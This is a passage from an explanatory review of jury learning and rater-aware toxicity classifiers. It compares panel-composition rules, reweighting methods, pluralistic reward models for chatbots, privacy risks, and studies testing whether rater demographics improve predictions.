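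If raters differed only in strictness, replacing lenient panel members with strict ones would have the same effect as lowering the toxicity threshold of a model that does not distinguish between raters. More comments would count as toxic, but their ranking by toxicity would stay the same. A panel can change that ranking only if the model has learned that some people object to particular kinds of comment. The published errors do not show how often the model has learned this.

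### Raters without past ratings

Everyone on a jury-learning panel has to be a rater in the training data, so a forum that wants its own members on the panel must first persuade them to rate a set of comments. For a newcomer with a known profile but no ratings, the best guide to accuracy is the error of 0.81 from the version that used only group features.

Narrow juror descriptions match few raters. The test data included just 54 raters who were Hispanic, male and conservative, so 100 random panels with several such seats would keep reusing the same people. The interface rejects a request when too few raters match. The ratings also become outdated. A panel built today from the Kumar data would reflect opinions from 2021 or earlier, including opinions about words whose meaning has since changed.

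Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, tried to replace past ratings with a written description of each rater. The model's input is a comment and a short text about the rater, covering traits such as age, race, education and politics. The input can also include the rater's survey answers, such as whether they think toxic comments are a problem and whether they have been a target of them. On the Kumar data, the error was 0.88 with the comment alone, 0.79 with the demographic profile added, and 0.69 with both the profile and the survey answers added.

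Adding an identification number for each rater raised the error of Fleisig and colleagues' model from 0.69 to 0.74, whereas identifying the individual rater brought the biggest improvement in Gordon and colleagues' system. When both systems used the same demographic attributes plus rater numbers, the error was 0.80 for Fleisig's and 0.61 for Gordon's. The difference probably arises because Fleisig's model received the number as text, and a language model can do little with an arbitrary number, while Gordon's system learned a separate embedding for each person.

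The 0.69 does not show that survey answers are enough to predict a new person's ratings. Fewer than 9% of the distinct sets of answers belonged to more than one rater, so a full set nearly identifies a person. The researchers held back comments rather than people for testing, so the model had usually seen other ratings alongside the same set of answers and could have learned how strict that person was. Raters also answered the questions about their experience of toxic content after the rating task, which may have influenced their answers.

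Fleisig's system also chooses its own panel. A second language model names the group that a comment attacks, and the system predicts ratings for raters who belong to that group. The researchers checked 100 comments by hand and found that the named groups were exactly right for 58 and at least partly right for 81. For the other 19, the system would predict ratings for the wrong people. The error in predicting the targeted group's average rating fell from 0.76 to 0.59, but each comment had only five raters, so that average must often come from one or two people.

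More recent systems put a person's earlier ratings into a language model's prompt. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which teams predicted how individual raters would judge irony, sarcasm, paraphrases and whether one statement follows from another. For their entry, *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), Sorensen and Choi first trained a model on more than 40 datasets in which people's answers vary, then filled the prompt with as many of one rater's labelled examples as would fit.

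Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, predicted individual raters' answers using only ten examples per rater. They combined these predictions to estimate how all the raters' answers would divide, and report results competitive with other methods. Ten examples is not much to ask of a new panel member. But it is uncertain how well this would work for jury learning, because two of the competition's four datasets had only four raters each and the task did not involve choosing a panel.

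### Clusters and demographic experts

Another way to cope with sparse ratings is to pool them. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups raters who tend to agree into clusters and gives each cluster one output. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues had suggested this idea for large datasets. The paper reports better results than both majority-vote training and separate models for each rater, with less computing. The drawback for jury learning is that members of a cluster may have nothing in common except their answers, so a developer cannot give seats to older people or to Muslims by choosing clusters. Some researchers still model every rater when the pool is small, as *QuMATL* (2025) does on datasets with 10 and 13 raters.

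Xu and colleagues kept the individual raters but changed the network that combines the embeddings. Their model, DEM-MoE, contains several small networks called experts. A gate takes the text, rater and demographic embeddings and gives each expert a score. Only the two or three highest-scoring experts process the input, and the model combines their outputs, giving more weight to those with higher scores. Extra terms in the training objective penalise sending everything to the same expert and penalise similarity between experts. Xu and colleagues hope that some experts will specialise in patterns common in particular demographic groups.

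The team tested DEM-MoE against several other models, including their own version of jury learning. On the Kumar toxicity data, DEM-MoE had the lowest error for every demographic attribute. It also did well on ratings of offensiveness and of doctors' communication. On chatbot safety, where raters' profiles did little to predict their ratings, a fine-tuned language model was best, and DEM-MoE sent nearly all its inputs to two of its expert subnetworks.

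Jury learning often came second in these tests but did much worse on the toxicity data, the dataset on which Gordon and colleagues had reported their results. Xu and colleagues used a different language model for the text than Gordon and colleagues did. They also report that the raters in the toxicity training and test sets overlapped by only 40%, compared with 85% to 92% for the other datasets. Jury learning relies heavily on knowing the individual rater, so the lack of training ratings from many test raters may explain part of its poor result. DEM-MoE faces the same difficulty, because it gives every unfamiliar rater the same default embedding and can tell them apart only by their profiles.

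The comparison does not prove that demographic experts caused the improvement. Xu and colleagues argue that model size was not responsible, since some larger models did worse. But DEM-MoE has 2.47 million trainable weights and their version of jury learning has 0.49 million, so size could have mattered in that comparison. DEM-MoE's advantage also shrank when they averaged the predictions for each item, which is closer to what a panel does. It was then about as accurate as the other leading models on toxicity and politeness.

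### Verdicts without deliberation

Gordon and colleagues modelled jury learning on real juries, in which someone selects several people to vote, but they left out discussion. A jury-learning verdict combines 12 separate predictions, so no panel member can respond to another.

The simulated panel members cannot deliberate, which can matter when one of them knows something the others do not. Suppose one of 12 members recognises a coded slur and gives the comment 4, while the other 11 see nothing wrong and give it 0. The mean is 0.33, so the comment stays up. In a jury room, that person could explain what the word means and might change the others' minds. With jury learning, the developer can only give more seats to people who would recognise the slur, and has to work out in advance who they are.

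Discussion has drawbacks too. Jurors may give in to a confident speaker, and groups sometimes end up with more extreme views than their members started with. Predicting each juror's score separately avoids both problems and leaves every dissenting score visible. It is also the only practical option for a forum with thousands of new comments an hour, though the forum could still ask real people to discuss the few comments on which the predicted panels are closely divided.

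*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) also leaves out discussion among jurors. It used language models to play jurors with different profiles in controversial criminal cases, most of them from the United States. The simulated jurors tended to stick to their first impressions, and their ideology and affinity with the defendant affected their decisions. An emotional statement from the defendant could help or backfire. Most US courts require a unanimous verdict, according to the paper, but its results concern only how jurors might vote before a discussion that could change their minds.

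## Who should sit on the panel

Jury learning can return a verdict for any panel that can be drawn from the raters in its training data, so someone has to choose the panel. Accuracy tests cannot settle the choice, because a system might predict the scores of 12 conservatives and 12 liberals equally well and still return opposite verdicts for the two panels. Gordon and colleagues treat the choice as a moral one that the developer is responsible for, and offer examples instead of a rule.

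### Five rules and one comment

Suppose a Jewish referee awards a late penalty, and a fan writes on a football forum, "His lot always know what a penalty is worth." Some readers take "his lot" to mean referees and see an ordinary grumble, while others see the old stereotype about Jews and money. Suppose also that a model predicts how toxic different people would rate the comment, on a scale from 0 to 4. The predicted scores average 2.4 for Jewish raters, 2.0 for people trained to recognise antisemitism, 0.5 for other football fans and 0.8 for everyone else. The comment counts as toxic if the panel's mean score is 1 or more. Jewish people make up 2% of this imaginary country, and about a third of the rest are football fans.

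| Rule | Jewish raters | Trained raters | Other fans | Everyone else | Mean | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the population | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 0.70 | Not toxic |
| Match the forum's users | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0.50 | Not toxic |
| Half the seats to the group targeted | 6 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 1.55 | Toxic |
| Half the seats to people with relevant knowledge | 0 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 1.35 | Toxic |
| Equal seats for Jewish people, other fans and everyone else | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1.23 | Toxic |

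Matching the population is the easiest rule to defend in public, because it gives every person the same weight and nobody has to decide which groups deserve more. But Jewish raters' 2% share of 12 seats is about a quarter of a seat, which rounds to none, so the people the comment may insult have no say. A bigger panel barely helps, since with 100 seats, two would go to Jewish raters and the mean would be 0.73.

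The argument for matching the panel to the forum's users is that they live with its decisions. Gordon and colleagues describe an imaginary developer whose off-the-shelf classifier keeps making decisions her community disagrees with, until she builds a panel that resembles the community. But a forum's current users are the people who stayed. If Jewish fans have left because of comments like this one, a panel of users will be more tolerant of such comments, and more people may leave. Such a panel may also fail to represent the referee, who may never have used the forum.

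People in the targeted group bear most of the harm and are often better at recognising it. Gordon and colleagues suggest that LGBTQ+ people may know more about transphobic comments than the general public does. However, membership doesn't guarantee knowledge or agreement, and Goyal's team found that African American raters were sometimes more lenient than outsiders about the same comments. Giving the targeted group half the seats also works badly when a comment criticises a group that holds power. For example, few people would want a political party's members to fill half of a panel judging attacks on its leaders.

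Relevant knowledge matters most when a question has a correct answer. When doctors disagree about a scan, it makes sense to give more weight to those with the right training. In the football example, though, someone has to decide which knowledge is relevant. The six trained seats could instead go to the forum's longest-serving moderators, who know that fans say "his lot" about every referee. If they each scored the comment 0.4, the mean would drop to 0.55 and the comment would stay up.

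Giving each group equal seats, as some countries give every state the same number of senators, prevents a large group from outvoting a small one. But the result depends on how the developer divides people up. If the developer used six religious groups with two seats each, and the five non-Jewish groups averaged 0.7, the mean would be 0.98 and the comment would no longer count as toxic. Equal seats also give individuals very unequal influence, as in the table, where 2% of the population holds a third of the seats.

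The choice among these rules depends partly on what the panel has to decide. Whether the comment draws on a stereotype about Jews is largely a question of fact, and there is a good case for asking people who would recognise such a stereotype. How rude fans may be to referees is more for the forum to decide. A platform could put these questions to separate panels, but only if its raters had answered them separately, because a single toxicity score combines the two.

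### What moderators chose

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities, most of them on Discord, to design a 12-seat panel for an imaginary social network. Each moderator saw a sample of the comments the network might have to handle, then filled the seats by gender, race and political affiliation. The researchers analysed 16 panels and dropped the other two because the moderators had used "Other" to mean "anyone", while the system would have searched for raters who described themselves as "Other".

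The researchers compared these panels with the average make-up of the people who had rated each comment in the Kumar toxicity data, 74% of whom were White. The moderators' panels had 2.9 times the share of non-White members, or about nine of 12 seats, and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members. The second ratio is so large mainly because very few non-binary people had rated the comments. If their share was about 0.5%, two of 12 seats would be enough to produce that ratio.

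Thirteen moderators said they had aimed for diversity, equal representation or fairness, and ten gave priority to groups targeted in the sample comments. Four wanted more members of minorities, and one wanted fewer members of groups that might harm them. When asked why some groups had more say than others, seven mentioned relevant experience or knowledge and six mentioned past harm or marginalisation. The moderators were therefore mixing several rules. The reasons the researchers list do not include matching the panel to the population or to the network's users.

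The form may have encouraged this by listing seven racial categories side by side, since someone with 12 seats to fill can easily give one or two to each. The average panel included 5.7 of the seven. The moderators were also all under 35 and mostly White, and they were designing a panel for a hypothetical network.

When the team ran the 16 panels through the jury-learning system, on average, 13.6% of its decisions differed from those of a standard rater-blind classifier. Pairs of raters disagreed 46.4% of the time about the comments whose verdict changed, compared with 37.2% for the rest, so most of the effect was on comments that already divided people.

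The moderators' choices do not explain all of the 13.6%, because the jury system and the standard classifier are different models and would have disagreed about some comments even if the panels had matched the dataset's raters. Gordon and colleagues do not report how often that would have happened. Six moderators expected their panels to call more comments toxic, but the published figure includes changes in both directions. The study did not test whether the moderators preferred the new decisions to the old ones.

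### Reweighting the ratings

A developer can also change whose judgement counts without modelling individual raters. In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues do this with PAIR, a method adapted from opinion polling. It copies ratings from under-represented groups until the training data match a chosen population, and the developer then trains an ordinary classifier on the adjusted data.

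Each group's weight is its share of the population divided by its share of the raters. Suppose a tweet has six ratings from people of type A and three from people of type B, while the population is half A and half B. The weights are 0.5 ÷ 0.67 = 0.75 for A and 0.5 ÷ 0.33 = 1.5 for B. A rating from B should count twice as much as one from A, so PAIR includes each B rating twice, giving six from each type.

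The team tested this with simulated raters. For each of 3,000 real tweets, they took the share p of people who had called it offensive. They invented a lenient type A, who would call the tweet offensive with probability p − b, and a strict type B, who would with probability p + b, where b ranged from 0.05 to 0.30. They trained the language model RoBERTa on balanced ratings, on two sets with too few ratings from B, and on a set that PAIR had corrected.

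Unbalanced raters made the model's calibration worse but hardly affected its accuracy. Calibration here means how close the model's average predicted probability was to the average share of people who would call a tweet offensive. The calibration error grew as b increased, and PAIR reduced it to about the level seen with balanced data. F1 scores, which depend only on the model's yes-or-no answers, were similar for all the training sets.

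With six ratings from A and three from B, the expected share of "offensive" ratings is (6(p − b) + 3(p + b))/9, or p − b/3, ignoring cases where a probability reaches 0 or 1. If b is 0.3, the model learns probabilities that are about 0.1 too low. A tweet that 80% of the population finds offensive is still labelled offensive, at 70%. Only tweets that between 50% and 60% of the population find offensive get a different label. A forum that just needs a yes or no would see little difference, but one that hides comments above a 75% threshold, or publishes estimates of how much offensive content it carries, could get substantially wrong results.

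PAIR corrected the average across all tweets, but when Eckman and colleagues measured the error tweet by tweet, the results looked more like those for F1. For hate speech, which was much rarer in the data, PAIR brought a clear improvement only on tweets where opinion was nearly evenly split.

The simulation assumed that type A and type B judge differently. If a developer balances raters by gender when they actually disagree along political lines, copying ratings will achieve very little. Copying also adds no new opinions. If a group has only three raters, counting each of them twice doubles the influence of anyone unusual among them, and if it has none, there are no ratings to copy.

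Reweighting takes less work than choosing a panel and works with an ordinary classifier, which needs no information about raters after training. But it applies the same mix of people to every comment. A developer who doubled the weight of Jewish raters because of comments about Jews would also double their weight on comments about cooking. Changing the mix means retraining the model, and the finished classifier does not show who would have disagreed. Jury learning avoids these drawbacks, but it requires keeping a model of each rater. Both methods need a target mix of raters, and a census can provide it only if the developer has already decided that the raters should represent the population.

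### Whose preferences a chatbot learns

Chatbot developers face the same choice when they train a reward model on people's preferences between replies. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, a 2026 position paper, argues that averaging preferences or taking a majority vote suppresses minority viewpoints. The degree of suppression depends partly on how strongly the developer trains the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly.

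*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formula. After ideal training, the probability of a reply is proportional to its original probability multiplied by e^(kr), where r is its reward and k is how strongly training favours replies with higher rewards. If replies A and B were equally likely before training and 60% of raters prefer A, the odds of A over B become 1.5 to the power k. The chatbot then gives reply A 60% of the time if k is 1, 88% if k is 5 and 98% if k is 10. The raters' opinions are the same in all three cases, but when k is 10, the 40% who prefer B have almost no influence.

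With more than two replies, the largest group of raters does not always get its first choice. Halpern and colleagues show that, under ideal conditions, a single reward model ranks replies by their Borda score, which is how often a random rater would prefer the reply to a random alternative. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. Three people rank blue first, then red, then green. Across all the paired comparisons, red wins seven votes, blue six and green two, so the reward model ranks red first even though three of the five people like blue best.

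Many developers first reduce each comparison to a majority vote. Blue then wins, because it beats both red and green by three votes to two. This technical step decides between a compromise and the majority's favourite, though few people would think of it as political.

Neither procedure records how much people care. If each rater compares two replies once, an even split could mean everyone is nearly indifferent or two camps have strong, opposing views. Halpern and colleagues describe research showing that two comparisons per person can be enough to distinguish these cases, under certain assumptions about how preferences are structured.

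For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to study who gives such feedback. The researchers recorded each person's demographic profile, values and views on how a chatbot should behave. The participants then held 8,011 conversations, many about values or controversial subjects, with 21 language models and scored the replies from 1 to 100. The British and American samples roughly matched census figures for age, ethnicity and gender.

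The team used these scores to simulate letting different groups of participants choose a model. They took the model each group rated highest on average and checked how well it suited everyone else. Small groups were more likely than large ones to pick a model that suited people poorly. In the American data, groups of 100 White people tended to choose models that left non-White people worse off than the models chosen by representative groups of 100. The all-White groups' choices also tended to have higher average ratings across the whole population, so a developer who looked only at that average would have preferred the all-White panel.

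No model suited everyone. Even the most popular one in the American sample was a participant's top choice at most 45% of the time when it appeared among up to four models. PRISM does not show what would happen if developers trained separate reward models on these groups, because the experiment only involved choosing among existing chatbots from 2023. All the participants spoke English, and the full sample was still disproportionately White, Western and educated.

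### Reward models for groups

One response, known as MaxMin-RLHF, is to train a reward model for each group and then train the chatbot to raise the score of whichever group is worst off. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) found that this works poorly when the minority supplies too few ratings. In the paper's test, a majority preferred positive film reviews and a minority preferred short ones. The minority had to supply about 20% of the data before it did roughly as well as the majority. With fewer ratings, the minority's reward model was too inaccurate, so the chatbot was trained on a poor estimate of what that group wanted.

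Mukherjee and colleagues instead learn a set of common traits from everybody's ratings, and only the weight of each trait differs by group. Their chatbot beat the MaxMin version by up to 20% in win rate. The gain depends on groups having something in common, so a minority whose preferences are unrelated to the majority's would benefit less.

*PAFO* (2026) starts with a reward model trained on everyone's ratings, which mostly reflects the majority, and then further trains a copy on each minority's ratings. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) drops the comparisons on which a minority agrees with the general model, so that training concentrates on what is distinctive. It then gives less weight to the comparisons on which the minority and the general model disagree most, to keep the minority's model from becoming too one-sided. This may remove mistakes, but it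 also reduces a group's influence where its view is most unusual.

*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty when a reward model treats demographic groups differently, for example by matching human preferences less reliably for one group than for another. These groups are the people described in a prompt or the chatbot's users, so a model could avoid the penalty even if every rater came from the same group.

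Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, want a reply to appear at least roughly in proportion to the number of people who rank it first. If 51% prefer one reply and 49% another, standard methods without a restraining penalty always give the first. The paper's method would give each about half the time, without needing to know who belongs to which group. This seems fair when the question is which poem is better, but it is less attractive when the minority wants a dangerous answer, because some users would then receive it.

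A developer with separate reward models still has to decide which one to use for a given user. Guessing from the user's demographic profile applies a group's average to an individual. Letting users choose avoids that, though Halpern and colleagues warn that personalised chatbots may narrow what people read and reinforce what they already think.

### Choosing and packing the panel

In a US court, lawyers for both sides can object to jurors, and either side can bring a "Batson challenge" if it believes the other is removing people for a forbidden reason such as race. In jury learning, the developer normally picks the panel alone, but Gordon and colleagues suggest involving the community. Their imaginary developer lets community members try out different panels and agree on one.

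A developer who wants a particular result can choose a panel that produces it. In the football example, changing a population-matched panel to give Jewish raters two seats produces a mean of 0.98, and giving them three produces 1.13. Someone who wanted the comment removed could call three seats "fair representation", and someone who wanted to keep it could say the same of two. Either could use the search for a counterfactual panel to find how many seats to change.

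A developer can pack a panel without changing its published make-up. The system allows developers to name individual raters, so they could fill four seats for Jewish raters with the four most lenient Jewish raters in the dataset. Developers can guard against this by fixing the selection rule before looking at any verdicts, drawing members at random and recording every change.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that raters who understand how a system combines preferences can manipulate the outcome through the labels they give. Kim and colleagues design their method to limit this. Under it, the most a group can gain by misreporting its preferences depends on its share of the population.

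Gordon and colleagues also worry that platforms will use panels to escape blame. A company could say that "the jury" removed a post instead of defending its own policy, even though the raters never saw the post. The company chose the panel, the threshold and which posts to submit, and decided how much weight to give the verdict against a human moderator's opinion. Gordon and colleagues conclude that the company remains responsible.

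They recommend that companies publish the make-up of their panels and let outsiders try other panels in a public version of the interface. An activist whose posts keep disappearing could then see whether a panel with different politics would have left them up. For this to be useful, a company would also need to publish the threshold, the method of drawing members and the error for each group, since these all affect the verdict.

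### Raters' privacy

Publishing the full interface could expose the raters, because it shows each panel member's background and past ratings. Most full sets of survey answers in the Kumar data belong to just one rater, so an outsider who knew a few facts about someone might be able to find that person's record and learn the rest.

Removing names is therefore not enough. Kirk and colleagues gave participants pseudonymous identifiers, checked the text for personal details and banned attempts to identify anyone, but they acknowledge that risks remain. Eckman and colleagues note that even publishing the weights calculated from raters' attributes may raise confidentiality concerns. Gordon and colleagues propose warning raters that others might recover their attributes, and using differential privacy, which adds random noise so that one person's data has little effect on the finished model. But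 jury learning's accuracy improved most from learning how each individual differs from others, and enough noise to hide a person would probably remove some of that information.

The law limits what developers may record about raters, including many of the attributes they would want to use for assigning seats. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives special protection to data revealing ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, health or sexual orientation. An organisation may process such data only under specific exceptions, such as explicit consent, which the person can later withdraw.

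PRISM also let raters decline to answer any demographic question. Someone who does not state a religion cannot fill a seat reserved for Muslims, and people who fear the consequences of being identified may be the least likely to answer. A developer can reduce the risk of identification by collecting only the attributes that the composition rule needs, storing them apart from the ratings and publishing totals for the panel instead of individual profiles. Outsiders could then check the panel's overall make-up, but not whether the developer had picked unusually strict or lenient people.

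## Whether a rater's demographics improve a trained model's predictions

Recording a rater's race, religion or sexuality puts that person's privacy at risk, so a developer needs to know whether this information helps a model predict ratings better. Adding group features lowered the error of jury learning from 0.90 to 0.81, but other researchers who trained models on the same toxicity data found no benefit. The studies compared the demographic model with different baselines, and they also differ in whether the model had already learned from other ratings by the same people.

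### Real and shuffled groups

In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) added a layer for each social group to the design that gives each rater a separate output layer on top of a shared language model. The group layers sit between the language model and the raters' own layers. They built separate versions for gender, age, education and sexual orientation. In the age version, all raters aged 25 to 34 shared one layer and those aged 35 to 44 shared another. They trained these versions on 111,780 ratings by 5,002 people from the Kumar toxicity data.

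Extra layers add weights, which may improve a model whatever the layers represent. To check, the team also trained models with the raters shuffled among the groups, keeping group sizes roughly the same. If a rater's real gender carries useful information, the model with real groups should score higher than the one with shuffled groups. The table gives the average of the F1 scores for "toxic" and "not toxic", out of 100.

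| Raters | No group layers | Real groups | Shuffled groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.00 | 67.66 | 67.63 |
| Women | 62.23 | 62.25 | 62.41 |
| Non-binary people | 56.33 | 56.80 | 58.00 |

The sample had only 23 non-binary raters, and their scores varied by six or seven points between runs. None of the differences was statistically significant, either for these groups or for groups based on age, education or sexual orientation.

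All three models had a layer for each rater, trained on about 17 of that person's own ratings. The experiment therefore tested whether a group label improves predictions when a model already has some of the rater's past ratings, not how much the label helps when it is the only information about the rater. Because the team used one attribute at a time, the models also could not learn that, say, older women judge differently from both older men and younger women.

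### Known raters and new raters

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) used a larger model and full profiles. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, an open language model from Meta, on 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people in the United States. The ratings came from five tasks: the intimacy of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of emails, the safety of chatbot conversations and the sentiment of tweets.

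The model received either the text alone or the text with the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an ID number for the rater, or both. The team trained each version 30 times and tested it in two ways. The first test used new texts, rated by people whose other ratings were in the training data. The second used ratings from people who were not in the training data.

For raters who appeared in the training data, demographic profiles improved the predictions on all five tasks. ID numbers improved them much more, and adding the profile to the ID number made no substantial difference. For new raters, neither helped noticeably. An unfamiliar ID number gives the model no information, but a profile should have helped if the model had learned how people of a certain age or race tend to judge.

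Small effects would have been hard to detect in the test with new raters. For offensiveness, the model learned from the ratings of 183 people, and the team tested it on 53 others. If the training group matched the US population, about two dozen of its raters were Black. A model can learn how those particular people judge and still predict poorly how Black Americans judge on average. But the sentiment data had more than a thousand training raters, and profiles made little difference there either.

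Raters' ID numbers also helped the model reproduce disagreement. On the texts that divided raters most, the spread of its predictions was much closer to the real spread of ratings when the ID numbers were included.

### How a rare profile identifies a rater

Profiles can improve predictions for raters in the training data without improving them for new raters, because a rare profile works like an ID number. In the intimacy data, only one rater was a multiracial man aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, and the model trained on about 34 ratings per person. Suppose this man scores everything a point higher than most people, for reasons unrelated to his demographics. The model learns to add a point whenever his profile appears in its input, and its predictions for him improve. It would also add a point for a new rater with the same profile, without good reason.

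In the same data, 16 raters shared the most common profile, white women aged 18 to 24 with a college degree. Some are strict and some are lenient, so their differences largely cancel out. If strictness is unrelated to demographics, a profile shared by k raters captures about 1/k of the variance in strictness, which is all of it for the man above and a sixteenth for these women.

To test this, Orlikowski and colleagues compared known raters who had unique profiles with those who had the most common ones. Profiles greatly improved predictions for raters with unique profiles but did not consistently improve them for the others.

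The researchers also mention that people with rare profiles may have had unusual experiences that really do shape their judgements. The test with new raters cannot rule this out, because a profile that belongs to only one person never appears in both the training and test data. But if demographics mattered much in general, the common profiles should have helped as well, since the model had many more ratings to learn from.

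### Studies that found a benefit

Fleisig and colleagues found that, on the Kumar data, a written demographic profile reduced the error from 0.88 to 0.79 on the five-point scale, while ID numbers without a profile raised it to 0.92. This looks like the reverse of the Llama result, but Fleisig's model had less chance of learning what each ID number meant. It was much smaller and had to learn thousands of them, with about 20 ratings for each, while the Llama model had to learn 262 in the offensiveness data, with about 35 training ratings for each.

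Most of Fleisig's test raters also appeared in the training data, so the model could have used profiles to identify individual raters. A rough estimate of this effect uses the average of 1/k over all raters, where k is the number of raters who share a profile. This average equals the number of distinct profiles divided by the number of raters. Xu and colleagues count 2,535 profiles among 17,172 raters in these data, which gives 0.15. If strictness accounts for 39.5% of the variation in ratings, as stable individual differences did in D3CODE, recognising raters by their profiles would remove about 6% of the squared error (0.15 × 39.5%). The typical error would drop from 0.88 to about 0.85, which is less than a third of the improvement. Fleisig's profiles may have been more detailed than Xu's, which would make the share larger.

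Another of Fleisig's models supports the same conclusion. It used only a rater's race, social media use and opinion on whether toxic posts are a problem, and its error was also 0.79. On average, 31 raters shared each combination of answers, so by the same calculation, recognising individuals would have reduced the error by less than 0.01. However, race is the only demographic input of the three, and one of the others is an opinion on the subject of the ratings.

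Training may also have affected these figures. Giving the model only the rater's gender produced an error of 1.0, which is 0.12 higher than with no information about the rater. A well-trained model should not do worse with an extra attribute, because it can ignore that attribute. If training can raise the error by that much, a reduction of 0.09 in a single comparison is weak evidence that demographics help.

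Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, argue against the 2023 result, saying that separate layers for each rater cannot learn much from 20 ratings and that single attributes are too crude. Their model turns a rater's whole profile into a list of numbers. When two people have rated the same text, training moves their lists closer together if they gave the same label and further apart if they did not. The model combines a rater's list with the text to predict that rater's label.

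On part of the Kumar data, this model had an F1 score of 0.645, compared with 0.486 for a model that saw only the text. On a hate-speech dataset, the scores were 0.725 and 0.415.

Those gaps are weak evidence about the effect of demographics. The text-only model learned from majority labels, while the others learned from individual ratings, so the models differed in their training labels as well as their inputs. The text-only model's scores were also remarkably low. For comparison, about 45% of the toxicity test ratings were "toxic", so calling every comment toxic would have given an F1 of 0.62. The text-only model did better when it used other language models as its text encoder, and most of the other models' advantage then disappeared.

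| Text encoder | Toxicity: text only | Toxicity: with profile | Hate speech: text only | Hate speech: with profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | 0.486 | 0.645 | 0.415 | 0.725 |
| BERT | 0.593 | 0.629 | 0.698 | 0.708 |
| RoBERTa | 0.613 | 0.645 | 0.702 | 0.710 |

With BERT and RoBERTa, the gains from adding rater demographics are smaller than the variation between runs on hate speech, but a gain of 0.03 to 0.04 remains on toxicity. The researchers split the data by text, and their counts imply that about two thirds of the toxicity test raters and nearly all the hate-speech test raters also appeared in training. They did not test shuffled profiles, so some of the remaining gain could come from recognising individual raters.

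Zhang and Çöltekin also examined the list of numbers that their model had learned for each rater. In the toxicity data, a rater's 50 nearest neighbours shared that person's level of education 2.9 times as often as chance would predict. They take this as a sign that education is strongly associated with how people judge. But an untrained model would be a fairer comparison than chance, because the model computes each list from the rater's profile, so people with similar profiles would tend to be neighbours even before any training.

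### Comments that divide raters

Profiles might help only under certain conditions. Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, looked for those conditions in a dataset where 11,143 people had labelled comments as hateful, unclear or not hateful. They randomly split the data 1,400 times into training and test sets that shared no comments or raters. For each split, they trained a simple classifier with and without profiles and compared the two by ROC AUC, which measures how well a model ranks hateful comments above non-hateful ones.

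Profiles tended to help more when raters disagreed about the test comments (a correlation of 0.26 with the gain) and less when they disagreed about the training comments (−0.32). If everyone agrees about a comment, its text is enough to predict their answers, and if the training labels often conflict, the links between profiles and labels are hard to learn. Gains also tended to be larger when the training set was larger and when it included more of the test raters' profiles. But a regression on four such factors explained only 19% of the variation in the gain.

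The researchers illustrate the pattern with two of these divisions, and they include shuffled profiles as a control. AUC is out of 100 here.

| Test comments | Model | Text only | Shuffled profiles | Real profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly contested | Simple classifier | 64.7 | 64.5 | 66.0 |
| Highly contested | Fine-tuned BERTweet | 78.0 | 77.9 | 78.2 |
| Less contested | Simple classifier | 92.3 | 91.9 | 92.3 |
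| Less contested | Fine-tuned BERTweet | 90.4 | 90.1 | 90.4 |

In the top row, real profiles beat shuffled ones by 1.5 points for raters the model had never seen. The model could not have recognised these raters individually, so it had probably learned something true about groups. But the gain was small compared with the 13-point improvement in AUC from replacing the simple classifier with a better language model on the same comments. With the better model, profiles added only 0.2 points.

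Cai and Zafarani therefore designed a model that relies mainly on the text and uses the profile as a correction. It calculates a score from the text, then adds a demographic adjustment multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 that increases with the text model's uncertainty. With one of their settings, the model applies over 99% of the adjustment when the text model gives a comment a 50% chance of being hateful, and about 4% when the chance is 95%. This raised BERTweet's AUC by 0.3 points on the hate-speech data and 4.2 points on POPQUORN. A version that always applied the full adjustment did slightly better on the hate-speech data by this measure, so the benefit did not come from using profiles selectively.

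The researchers attribute the larger gain on POPQUORN to its contested comments and small number of texts. But they also tested the hate-speech model on new raters and the POPQUORN model on raters it had seen in training, because POPQUORN has only 262 raters. The POPQUORN model could therefore have used the profiles to identify individual raters.

### Why the results conflict

| Study | Test raters | Comparison model | Control with shuffled profiles | Effect of real profiles |
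|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orlikowski and colleagues, 2023 | Known | Already learned from each rater's ratings | Yes | No significant gain |
| Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025 | Known, then new | Text only, trained on individual ratings | No | Gain for known raters, almost none for new ones |
| Fleisig and colleagues | Mostly known | Text only, trained on average ratings | No | Error down from 0.88 to 0.79 |
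| Zhang and Çöltekin | Mostly known | Text only, trained on majority labels | No | F1 up by 0.01 to 0.31 |
| Cai and Zafarani | New for hate speech, known for POPQUORN | Text only | Yes | AUC up by about a point at best for new raters |

Differences in what information the models already had about raters explain much of the conflict between these results. A demographic profile adds little or nothing when the model has another way to identify the rater. Without one, a profile improves predictions for raters in the training data, partly by identifying them. For new raters, the benefit ranges from nothing to about a point of AUC.

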